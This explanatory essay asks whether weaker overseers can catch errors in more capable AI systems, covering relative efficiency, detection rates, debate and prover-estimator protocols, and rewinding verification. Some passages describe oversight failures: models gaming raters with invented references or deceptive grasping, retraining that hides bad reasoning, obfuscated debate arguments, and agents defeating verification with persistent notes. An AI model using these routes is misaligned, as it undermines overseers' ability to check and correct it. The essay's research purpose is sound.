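# Can Weaker Overseers Reliably Find Exploitable Errors in More Capable Systems?

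## What it means to find an exploitable error in a stronger system

Overseeing a stronger system means checking the work of something that does that work better than the checker. Patients do this when they question a surgeon's plan, as do investors when they decide that a share price is too high. This has become a practical problem in AI because companies train models to produce code, proofs and advice that the people responsible for them often could not have produced. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise systems whose work they could not do or judge unaided. These methods require the weaker party to find the stronger one's mistakes systematically rather than occasionally.

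An overseer is a person or model that checks another system's output and can accept, reject or correct it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it checks, measured on a stated task or scale. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) expresses this gap in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger side should score about ten times as much as the weaker. In the paper's model, a system's rating at an oversight task rises with its general ability only between two plateaus. On the lower plateau the system is too weak to do the task at all, and on the upper one extra ability no longer helps. A wide gap in general ability can therefore be a narrow gap on a specific task. The gap in the ability to check answers may also differ from the gap in the ability to produce them. *A Mathematical Theory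 of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that a false claim that breaks the rules of arithmetic or syntax is easy to detect, while other false claims take about as much expertise to detect as the right answer takes to produce.

### Four claims about error

Saying that a weaker overseer can find a stronger system's errors combines four separate claims: that the system makes errors, that the overseer can predict their direction, that the overseer can tell which particular output is wrong, and that the overseer can act on that knowledge.

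An overseer who says that a stronger system makes errors is usually right, but that claim alone is of little use. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, and a second model challenged its answers to pick out those worth trusting. Sonnet got 20.1% of the questions right, so someone with no knowledge of the subjects could have called every answer wrong and been correct about four times in five. Yet when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the answers, those it picked as trustworthy were right only 15.2% of the time, about seven percentage points less often than the rest and worse than a random selection would have done. Haiku tended to object when it knew a little about the subject and to accept answers it couldn't judge.

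Knowing the direction of an error and knowing which output is wrong also do not always go together. Someone who knows that their bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy knows the direction of every error and can correct them all. A reader who gets two contradictory answers to one question knows that at least one is wrong, but may not know which, or what the right answer is.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, gives AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example of an estimate that is wrong but not predictably wrong. Suppose that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star such as the Sun, which has roughly 10⁵⁷. Nobody should expect the estimate to be exact, since no instrument could weigh the Sun that finely. But it would be odd to predict that the system will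 guess 10% too low because it may overlook how light hydrogen atoms are. If a human can think of this correction, the system has presumably thought of it too and already applied it.

In symbols, let *I* stand for everything the observer knows and can work out. The system errs if its estimate differs from the truth. The observer can predict the direction of the error only if the average error, given *I*, differs from zero:

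E[estimate − truth | *I*] ≠ 0

Informally, the observer groups the cases that look alike to them and checks whether the errors in those cases cancel out. As far as any human can tell, the errors do cancel out in the hydrogen example.

The error must be predictable in advance, because many errors look predictable afterwards. Franzoni (2026), in a set of university lecture slides titled *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, describes a share whose true average dividend is unknown, so investors estimate it from past payments. When the company happens to pay a large dividend one year, the estimate rises and so does the price. Later dividends are ordinary, and the price falls back. A researcher with the whole record will see that prices fell after large dividends and may conclude that investors were foolish, though they had used all the information available at the time. To avoid this mistake, the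 researcher needs to fix a rule for predicting prices first, then test it on data that wasn't used to choose it. An overseer who reviews a system's failures already knowing the right answers can make the same mistake, and also needs to test a fixed rule on new data.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky calls the property in the hydrogen example efficiency, and an agent always has it relative to some observer. Arbital's entry defines epistemic efficiency, which concerns beliefs, as follows: "You cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates". Instrumental efficiency, which concerns action, means that the agent's strategy serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. Both definitions apply within a domain, so a system may be efficient at chess but not at giving directions.

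A later version appears in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There, Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which she is mistaken. The former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to nearly all players, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish, which can find his mistakes. Being somewhat better is not enough, because a moderately stronger player will usually win but still make blunders that the weaker player correctly recognizes. The gap has to be wide enough that, when a move looks bad, the weaker player does better to doubt their own analysis.

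The Alice and Bob wording is broader than Arbital's, which matters for AI models because most of their outputs are not numbers that can be too high or too low. For a list of answers, each right or wrong, predicting errors has to mean telling the wrong answers from the right ones. The prediction also has to go beyond what the system itself reports. If a model assigns an answer a 60% probability, an observer who expects such answers to be wrong 40% of the time has added nothing to the model's own estimate. So a system is efficient relative to an observer in a domain if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors there or pick out which outputs are wrong.

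### Prices, arbitrage and short selling

The word "efficient" comes from economics. A market price is the price at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers offer. People who think a share is too cheap can buy it, which pushes the price up. Arbitrageurs do this professionally, buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of a contract on German government bonds that trades at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. If both prices then settle at 242,500, the trade earns 2,500 marks on each side. Such trades close the gap, though in practice they need capital and carry risk.

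To profit from a price that is too high, a trader who does not own the asset has to sell it short. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's bulletin *An Introduction to Short Sales*, an investor borrows a share, sells it for $60, buys it back for $40, returns it to the lender and keeps $20, less costs. If the price rises to $80 instead, the investor loses $20, and the potential loss is unlimited because the price can in theory keep rising.

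When many well-funded traders can bet in both directions, any pricing error that one of them can see is a chance to profit, and trading on it removes the error. Economists call the resulting prices efficient because they already reflect the available information. Franzoni lists several definitions of efficiency and identifies one as testable, which is that nobody can earn abnormal profits (profits beyond a fair reward for risk) by trading on a given body of information. Yudkowsky defines efficiency relative to an observer instead of a body of information, so it depends on what the observer can work out as well as what they know.

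Prices can be efficient in this sense even when people can guess which way they will move. Suppose a share has a 90% chance of rising by $1 each day and a 10% chance of falling by $9. A forecaster who bets on a rise every day will be right nine times in ten but earn nothing on average. Predictability also depends on the time span. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, describes share and bond prices as unpredictable over days or weeks, but their broad course as quite foreseeable over three to five years.

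House prices can stay too high because people can bet on them rising but not on them falling. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a boom town with 10,000 houses for sale. Twenty thousand buyers believe that prices can only rise, and 10,000 fund managers expect them to fall. The managers are right, but nobody can borrow a particular house, sell it and buy it back later. They can only stay away while the optimists bid against one another until half of them give up, so the price stays too high even though informed people know it is. A house priced far too low would sell within a week, because any of those managers could buy it. Overpriced houses should therefore be common in such a town and bargains rare.

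Yudkowsky calls a market like this one inexploitable because nobody can gain from correcting its prices, even if they are wrong. An efficient price is also inexploitable, because it contains no error that the observer can see. The book's remaining term, adequacy, concerns results. A health system would be inadequate if it failed to use a well-known way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each, even if no doctor or official stood to gain by changing it.

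*Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of the same book, gives a real example. Outside economists argued for years that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and Yudkowsky thought they were plainly right. An investor who agreed could not profit from it, because share prices already reflected the bad policy, and trading shares would not have changed it. The observers could identify the wrong decision and the direction of the error, but they had no way to act on that knowledge.

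An exploitable error is one that the observer can identify better than chance and can also act on, by correcting, rejecting, betting or retraining. Whether the observer can act depends largely on their position. A homeowner in a boom town can sell at the inflated price, but a fund manager with no way to bet against local house prices can't profit from the same error. An overseer with authority to reject an AI model's answer can act without finding someone to take the other side of a bet.

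### Catching errors reliably

Judging whether an overseer does better than chance requires two numbers, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. *Beyond detection rate*, an introduction to the statistics of detection, sorts an observer's verdicts into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The catch rate is the share of real errors that the overseer flags (hits), and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly flags (false alarms). An overseer who flags everything has a catch rate of 100% but is useless, because the false-alarm rate is also 100%. A flag is evidence of an error only when the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate, and an overseer can nearly always raise both by becoming more suspicious.

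The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how rare errors are. If ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who catches 80% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5% will flag eight real errors and about fifty correct outputs, so only about one in seven flagged outputs is actually wrong.

Both rates also depend on which errors are in the test. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who already had symptoms. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers that it had not written and measured its sensitivity as d′, the distance between the evidence for "wrong" and for "right" in units of their spread. Sensitivity was 2.57 for hard wrong answers, 3.07 for easy ones and 5.08 for answers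 unrelated to the question. Under the textbook assumption of two equal bell curves, and at a false-alarm rate of 5%, those values correspond to the same model catching about 82%, 92% and more than 99.9% of the errors.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checking models with 15 answering models and found that wrong answers from stronger models were harder to detect, partly because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, adds that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching those of the model it has to check, particularly when the two come from the same family. Han concludes that checkers should be tested on that model's own errors, not synthetic ones.

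Anyone who claims that an overseer finds errors reliably should therefore report its catch rate on errors that were not selected for being easy, along with the false-alarm rate that accompanied it. Few published figures meet this standard. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The models found practically everything in the first batch, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting information that a careful reader would look for. The best system then caught 71. That number depends partly on how hard Litvak made the errors, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the mistakes psychologists really make. The same system made 512 comments. Litvak did not check how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were false alarms, and some may well have identified genuine faults in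 the original papers.

### Three views

One view is that a sufficiently stronger system leaves no errors that a weaker overseer could predict. Another is that checking work is easier than producing it, so an overseer can catch mistakes in work it could never have done itself. A third view, from financial economics, is that errors survive wherever correcting them is unprofitable, even when many people can see them.

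## The view that a much stronger system leaves nothing to find

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once a system is far enough ahead of an observer, the observer can no longer predict any of its errors. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Any reasoning by which the observer predicts an error is also open to the stronger system.
2. The stronger system corrects every bias it knows of.
3. So the observer cannot predict its errors.

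Under this argument, the system can still be wrong, even badly wrong. But in the hydrogen example from Arbital and in general, Yudkowsky denies that a person could know something about the error that the system had not already used.

Probability theory gives this an exact form. Let *I* again stand for what the observer knows and can work out, and let *J* stand for the same thing in the system's case. Step 1 amounts to saying that *J* contains everything in *I*. Step 2 amounts to saying that the system's estimate is the average value of the truth given *J*. Then:

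E[estimate | *I*] = E[ E[truth | *J*] | *I* ] = E[truth | *I*]

The last equality holds because averaging over small groups of cases, and then averaging the results over a larger group, gives the average for the larger group. The observer's expected error is therefore zero.

Suppose an observer has a barometer, and a forecasting system has the same barometer and a radar. The system forecasts an 80% chance of rain on half of low-pressure days and a 40% chance on the other half, and it rains at exactly those rates. The observer cannot distinguish the two kinds of day using the barometer alone. Across all low-pressure days, the forecasts average 60%, and it rains on 60% of the days. Many individual forecasts turn out badly, but the observer cannot use the barometer to predict which ones or in which direction.

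A commenter under Arbital's entry offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The commenter assumes that an AI never knowingly stays biased, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own work. If humans could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, so it would be knowingly staying biased, which contradicts the first assumption. The proof works only if "better" means better in every case. One chess player can be better than another overall and still miss a tactic that the other sees. Defining superintelligence in a way that rules this out assumes most of what the proof is supposed to establish.

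Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to plans. If someone predicts that a powerful AI will pursue its goal by one method, and a person can think of a more effective method in five minutes, the prediction is probably wrong. If the prediction is right, either the person's method has a hidden flaw or the AI's has a hidden strength. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* recommends picturing such an AI as a device that looks ahead to the result of every possible output and always produces the output that best serves its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this picture with the supposedly brilliant AI in the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, which tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city on rockets and dropping it. In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether Ultron had better options, and it promptly listed several.

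### Doubting your own analysis

If Magnus Carlsen plays a move that looks bad to you, you look at the board again for what you missed instead of celebrating. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It to describe the respect they think people owe any much stronger system. In Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky adds that when a chess program makes an odd move, the only explanation an ordinary player should expect to understand is that the move gave the best chance of winning. The player should not explain it by saying that the program likes to move its pawns.

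How much to doubt an apparent error depends on how often each side errs. Suppose an amateur recognizes every real blunder but also mistakes one sound move in twenty for a blunder. Against an opponent who blunders on one move in ten, about 69% of the moves that look like blunders really are. Against an opponent who blunders once in a thousand moves, only about 2% are. The amateur judges equally well in both games, but in the second, nearly every apparent blunder is a sound move that the amateur has misjudged. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to large gaps.

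Even 2% is about twenty times that opponent's overall blunder rate, however, so the amateur's suspicion is still some evidence of a blunder. Efficiency in the strict sense requires that moves that look bad to the amateur are no more likely to be blunders than the rest, which happens only if the few remaining blunders are of kinds the amateur cannot see. Strong players tend to eliminate obvious blunders first, so this may be nearly true of Carlsen and a beginner. But where it is only nearly true, an overseer who would do badly by rejecting every suspicious output could still gain by passing those outputs to a better checker.

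Yudkowsky and Soares allow for exceptions in their other main example, the stock market. They claim only that you cannot beat the market in most stocks most of the time, and some of their friends made good money by predicting earlier than others how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. If a claim about AI were qualified in the same way, it would allow an overseer to find an occasional error but would still rule out a reliable method for finding them.

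### What the observer may have that the system lacks

The observer can have information that never reached the system. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes a weather forecaster whose judgment you trust completely, but who does not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If she puts the chance of rain at 5%, you can predict that her figure is too low, however good she is at meteorology. Elga's advice is to adopt the probability that she would give if she knew about the seeding:

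P(rain | her probabilities are P′) = P′(rain | *X*)

Here *X* is information that you have and the forecaster lacks. You still defer to her reasoning but not to her evidence, and your advantage lasts only until somebody tells her *X*.

Uneven ability is harder to remedy. Yudkowsky writes that an efficient system must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use, and to think of any useful strategy that humans can think of. High average performance does not guarantee either ability. Superhuman Go programs, for instance, have lost games to much weaker players. According to Arbital, chess programs also fall short of the full standard, since a grandmaster with hours to think might sometimes find a better move.

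A forecaster can be better than you for every bet you might make and still err in a way you can predict. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) treats deferring to an expert as preferring the expert's opinions to your own for any decision. *Local Trust*, an online essay based on that work, gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain using only four probabilities.

| Alice's forecast | Share of days | How often it then rains |
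|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Someone who knows only that it rains on 40% of days should let Alice decide whether to take any bet on rain. But when she forecasts a 75% chance of rain, anyone with this table should believe the chance is 70%. Her expertise on rain does not make her an expert on her own forecasts, though the proof underlying Arbital's entry assumed that it would.

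The correction helps little in this case. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the average squared error is 0.240 for a person who always says 40%, 0.146 for Alice, and 0.145 for Alice with the correction. Her record contains a real and predictable error, but an overseer who finds it reduces her average squared error by less than one percent. The example also suggests that a weaker overseer might look for errors in a record of past forecasts, because keeping a tally of forecasts takes much less skill than making them, although a system that kept the same tally could correct itself.

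Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely right. If a trusted forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that she had lost her mind. This advice is sensible for forecasters but harder to apply to a system that people consult because they expect it to discover surprising truths. An overseer who rejects everything that sounds absurd will catch errors like the eggplant forecast but will also reject some real discoveries.

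### Corrections that training does not reward

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful system to correct its false beliefs. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that there is only one reality to predict, so systems that get better at prediction tend to arrive at the same predictions. If a model still makes a particular mistake, more data and computing power may remove it without anyone having to identify it. According to Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, the process that made a system powerful may already have removed its flaws, or the system may remove them later by improving itself. The entry makes an exception for a system that developers create by applying large amounts of computing power to known algorithms, and then somehow prevent from modifying itself or building other systems to help it.

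Training removes a mistake only if it penalizes that mistake. Suppose the people rating a model's answers to medical questions share a false belief about diet. The model may have learned from research papers that contradict the belief, which would give it the information to correct the error. But the raters give the correct answer a lower rating, so training pushes the model towards the popular one. A doctor who reads the answers can predict the error and its direction without being more capable than the model in general.

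In this example, the model may contain an accurate account and still give a false answer. Step 2 of the argument treats a bias that the system could detect as one that it will correct in its answers. The difference matters to an overseer, who normally checks answers. Developers can retrain the model to fix the error, but only after the doctor has pointed it out.

### Flawless by the system's own aims

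Arbital's definition of instrumental efficiency measures a strategy by how well it serves the agent "under its own preferences". A parent may set up a chess program to give a six-year-old an enjoyable game, and the program may then checkmate the child in eight moves. No human could have played better to win, but the parent can see at once, without any skill at chess, that checkmating the child so quickly was a mistake.

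The efficiency argument does not imply that a more capable system will make fewer mistakes of this kind. *If Anyone Builds It* states, "Accuracy converges; steering does not", where steering means choosing actions that bring about a goal. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and more skill will not make them want the same outcome. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Training can correct a system's false belief because the belief makes its predictions fail. But if the system has an aim that matches its developers' wishes in every training case but not elsewhere, no prediction fails, so nothing in training reveals the problem.

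An overseer may therefore have good grounds to expect that a system's aims are wrong, even when the system is far more capable. Finding the particular outputs that do harm is harder, because the overseer must also foresee their effects. Yudkowsky compares this with showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they do not know. In his view, an AI whose plans people can fully understand before it acts must be weaker than people in that domain. If he is right, people could not safely check the plans for which they would most want a superhuman system. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving has debated this conclusion with him.

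### Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky uses efficiency partly to explain why corporations are not superintelligences. Share prices often rise as soon as a company dismisses its chief executive, because many investors had seen for years that the company was making a mistake. Those investors could not see such a mistake in a superintelligence that was efficient relative to them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under the entry that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on a system being efficient relative to humans. That property roughly means being "smarter in every way", whereas most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. Christiano saw no qualitative change in the safety problem, and no sudden change in economic value, at the point where the last human advantage disappears. The only change there is that it becomes harder for humans to do anything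 useful. He even thought that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and he was willing to assume, as a first step, a system that is efficient relative to an average college graduate. Such a system would presumably at least understand instructions as well as a graduate does.

Yudkowsky answered that we should expect efficiency from a system with enough cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs provide precedents. He conceded that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusions.

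Christiano's objection makes the argument about predictable errors less relevant to safety without refuting it. A system could be far better than any human at breaking into computers and still make elementary mistakes in contract law. Its overseers could then catch errors every day, and correctly report that the system was not efficient relative to them, without being able to recognize an attack. The argument also gives them no reason to stop checking the contracts. Whether an overseer's remaining advantages are useful depends on whether they are in the areas where dangerous errors occur, which a general comparison of ability does not show.

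### When the stronger system predicts its overseers

Relative efficiency also applies to the people who rate a model's answers, since a stronger model may be able to predict their errors. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". Random errors would mostly cancel out over many ratings, but regular ones do not, so a model that learns to predict ratings accurately has to learn the errors too.

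Suppose raters mark answers for quality but add two points for detailed references, because references look careful and the raters don't have time to check them. A sound answer worth seven points gets seven, while a worse answer worth six gets eight if it includes invented references. Training the model to get higher marks will push it towards inventing references, even if nobody intended this and the model has no goal of deceiving them. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people judged video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

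Yudkowsky expects that a system would kill its operators if it perfectly learned how they assign rewards and then perfectly maximized those rewards. Training in practice stops far short of this extreme, and how much harm the raters' errors do along the way is an empirical question. When OpenAI researchers trained a model to write summaries in 2020, they used a second model to predict which summaries people would prefer. As they trained the first model harder to raise its predicted score, people at first liked its summaries more and then less, while the predicted score kept rising.

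Overseers who use their findings to retrain a system should expect their catch rate to fall even if retraining works as intended. Suppose an overseer catches 80 of a model's 100 errors, and retraining removes 70 of those 80 and none of the others. The overseer can then catch only ten of the remaining 30 errors, so the catch rate has dropped from 80% to 33% although the model has improved. Yudkowsky warns that retraining can also hide errors, because training a model against a detector of bad reasoning produces partly better reasoning and partly bad reasoning that is harder to detect. If ten of the 70 errors had become undetectable to the overseer instead of disappearing, the overseer would still catch ten errors after retraining, but the model would be making 40 instead of 30.

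## The view that checking is easier than producing

An overseer who cannot predict a system's errors may still be able to test its answers. Someone who asks a stronger system for the factors of 8,633 and receives 89 and 97 can check the answer in a minute by multiplying them. Finding the factors by trying each prime in turn would mean testing 24 primes. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but finding the factors may be beyond any existing computer.

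The stronger system could do the same multiplication, so the test is useful only where training or the system's own aims have left errors that the system could have corrected. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and others have built on this asymmetry between checking and producing, arguing that a weak judge can supervise much stronger systems if the rules for presenting an answer make false claims easy to expose.

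### Answers that are quick to check

Computer scientists call a task quick if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check. For example, if the question is whether a school can fit all its classes into one week, the evidence is a filled-in timetable. Finding a timetable that works can take a very long search, but anyone can check it for clashes.

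An overseer who tolerates a small chance of error can check even more. Suppose a system multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the result C. Repeating the work by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test in which the overseer picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time, so it passes ten tests, each with a new random column, less than once in a thousand attempts.

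A claim that no solution exists is often harder to check. If the system reports that no timetable fits, it may have no short proof to provide, and an overseer who can't search through all the timetables then has nothing to inspect.

### Questioning a prover

The overseer can also ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty right answers in a row would therefore give the man very good evidence that the colours differ, even though he still can't see the difference.

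In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that a quick verifier can check answers this way for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe.

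However, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result does not extend to computations that consult a black box, which is anything whose answers the verifier can obtain but whose inner workings it can't see, such as human judgment or an outside database. Other theorems rule out efficient verification for black-box computations in general. To check an AI model's answer to a question that depends on human judgment, the verifier therefore needs help, perhaps from a second powerful system, or has to limit itself to certain kinds of question.

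### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate, a method in which two powerful AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and training rewards the one that the judge picks. The judge does not need to be able to answer the question, because training rewards each debater for exposing the other's false statements.

Suppose a debater states a false total for a list of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time for only a few additions. The rules also require the debater to state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge confirms that the two subtotals add up to the total. Since the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too. The honest opponent can add up both halves, so it names a false one. The first debater must then split that half into two quarters and give a subtotal for each. Every round halves the disputed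 part, so after ten rounds only one number remains. The first debater has by then stated a false value for that number, and the judge can see the true value on the list.

The judge has done ten additions and one comparison instead of 1,023 additions. A dishonest opponent who challenges a correct total fails, because every subtotal it objects to is correct and so is the last number. The longer the list, the more additions the judge avoids. Even with as many entries as the Sun has hydrogen atoms, the debate would take only about 190 rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a quick judge can settle any PSPACE problem by hearing a debate, and their proof still works when the computation consults a black box.

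The same narrowing can happen in ordinary work. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI system writing a large piece of software and another reviewing it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to the step that calls a library, a collection of ready-made code. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library the company runs, and a person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

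### Flaws that neither debater can find

The honest debater wins the game with 1,024 numbers because it always knows which half is wrong. The 2018 proof guarantees this knowledge by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles and found that a dishonest debater can often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

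Suppose the 1,024 numbers are now the costs of the parts of a large building, and each takes a surveyor a day to work out. One of them is far too low. The honest debater knows from long experience that nobody could put up such a building for the stated total, but it can't tell which cost is wrong or pass its experience on to the judge. Each time it has to name the half with the error, it can only guess. It will guess right all ten times in about one in 1,024 debates. In the rest, the judge checks a cost that is correct, and the dishonest debater wins.

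Making the judge more suspicious does not solve this. If all the costs had been right, a dishonest opponent could still have claimed there was an error somewhere, and the judge would have seen the same long argument, a similarly vague objection and one step that turned out to be correct. Even a judge who checked 100 costs at random would find the single error only about one time in ten.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can deny this by claiming that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, since the honest debater might explain to the judge that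 testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it.

Their debates about physics problems troubled them more, because they could build arguments of this kind for every question they had been studying. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, argues for the claim, and repeats. After ten such claims, a wrong answer rests on about five false ones, and even the debater doesn't know which. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two that they had worked out less than halfway already had about 30 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

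Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes for debate had been "overly optimistic". In their view, a judge can rely on an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong. This excludes much of what experts know. For example, a doctor may be rightly 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can check step by step.

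### Betting on the flaw

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, but this gives up most of the saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the opponent's job. One system, the prover, still splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and no longer has to say which part is wrong. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward is larger the further off the probability is, but only if the prover gets the direction right. A human judges the last part.

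In the building example, the estimator believes that one cost is wrong but doesn't know which, so it gives each half a 1/2 chance of containing the error. After the prover picks a half and splits it, each quarter gets a 1/4 chance, and the single cost left after ten rounds gets 1/1,024. The prover doesn't know where the error is either. If it says that the estimator is too pessimistic about this cost, it will nearly always be right and gain 1/1,024, but once in 1,024 times it will have picked the wrong cost and will lose 1,023/1,024. Its average gain is:

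(1,023/1,024) × (1/1,024) − (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 0

The rules also give the prover a small reward if its claim agrees with the estimator's opening verdict. Here that verdict is that the total is wrong, so the prover gets no reward for hiding a flaw so well that even it can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't reliably tell from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. That term is 64 for two parts but more than a billion for ten, so each split must have few parts.

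This protection puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose all 1,024 costs are right, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. An honest prover can call the last probability too pessimistic and always be right, but it gains only 1/1,024. A doubt of a tenth of a percent about each cost is enough to reject the total, and the prover can hardly show that so small a doubt is unreasonable.

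Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that honest provers succeed to stable arguments. An argument is stable if, whenever the chance of error in each part is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. When a claim needs both of its parts to be true, ρ is 2. Over ten rounds of halving, the theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. Making the estimator accurate enough for such a small reward to count would take more work than checking all 1,024 costs.

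Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%, however many studies there are. An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The last three of the six listed authors found and fixed the error.

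The prover must also be able to answer every subquestion that its argument raises. A model that identifies a right answer by trained intuition but can't give the steps that support it doesn't meet this condition. The judge may reject a true claim if the prover can't complete a stable argument for it. Neither condition is needed to protect against false claims, so an overseer using this method will reject some correct answers but should rarely accept wrong ones.

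### Resetting the prover

In standard debate, the judge relies on one of the two strong systems to argue for the truth. Guan and colleagues avoid that assumption by using developers' ability to save an AI model's exact state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, which they can't do with a person.

Suppose a system has sorted a million records and reports that most of them support some conclusion. A verifier could check a few records, but the system could adapt each answer to the earlier questions. To prevent this, the verifier saves the system's state just after the sorting and restores it before every question. The system then has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can do no better than fix all its answers in advance.

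A few checks are enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers changed. If a robust conclusion is false, more than that fraction of the answers must be wrong. When the fraction is 1% and the conclusion is false, a verifier who checks 300 answers at random will find at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time, even if there are a billion answers. The verifier must also ask further questions to establish that the answers lead to the stated conclusion.

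Guan and colleagues tested their method on computations that called a simple image classifier up to 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 of those calls. Verifying became faster than repeating the computation at about seven million calls, and took an eighth as long for the largest computation. The test measured calls and running time on computations that were already robust, and did not measure how many real questions are like that. The guarantee also fails if the prover has storage that the verifier does not reset, so an AI agent that can leave itself notes in a file could cheat.

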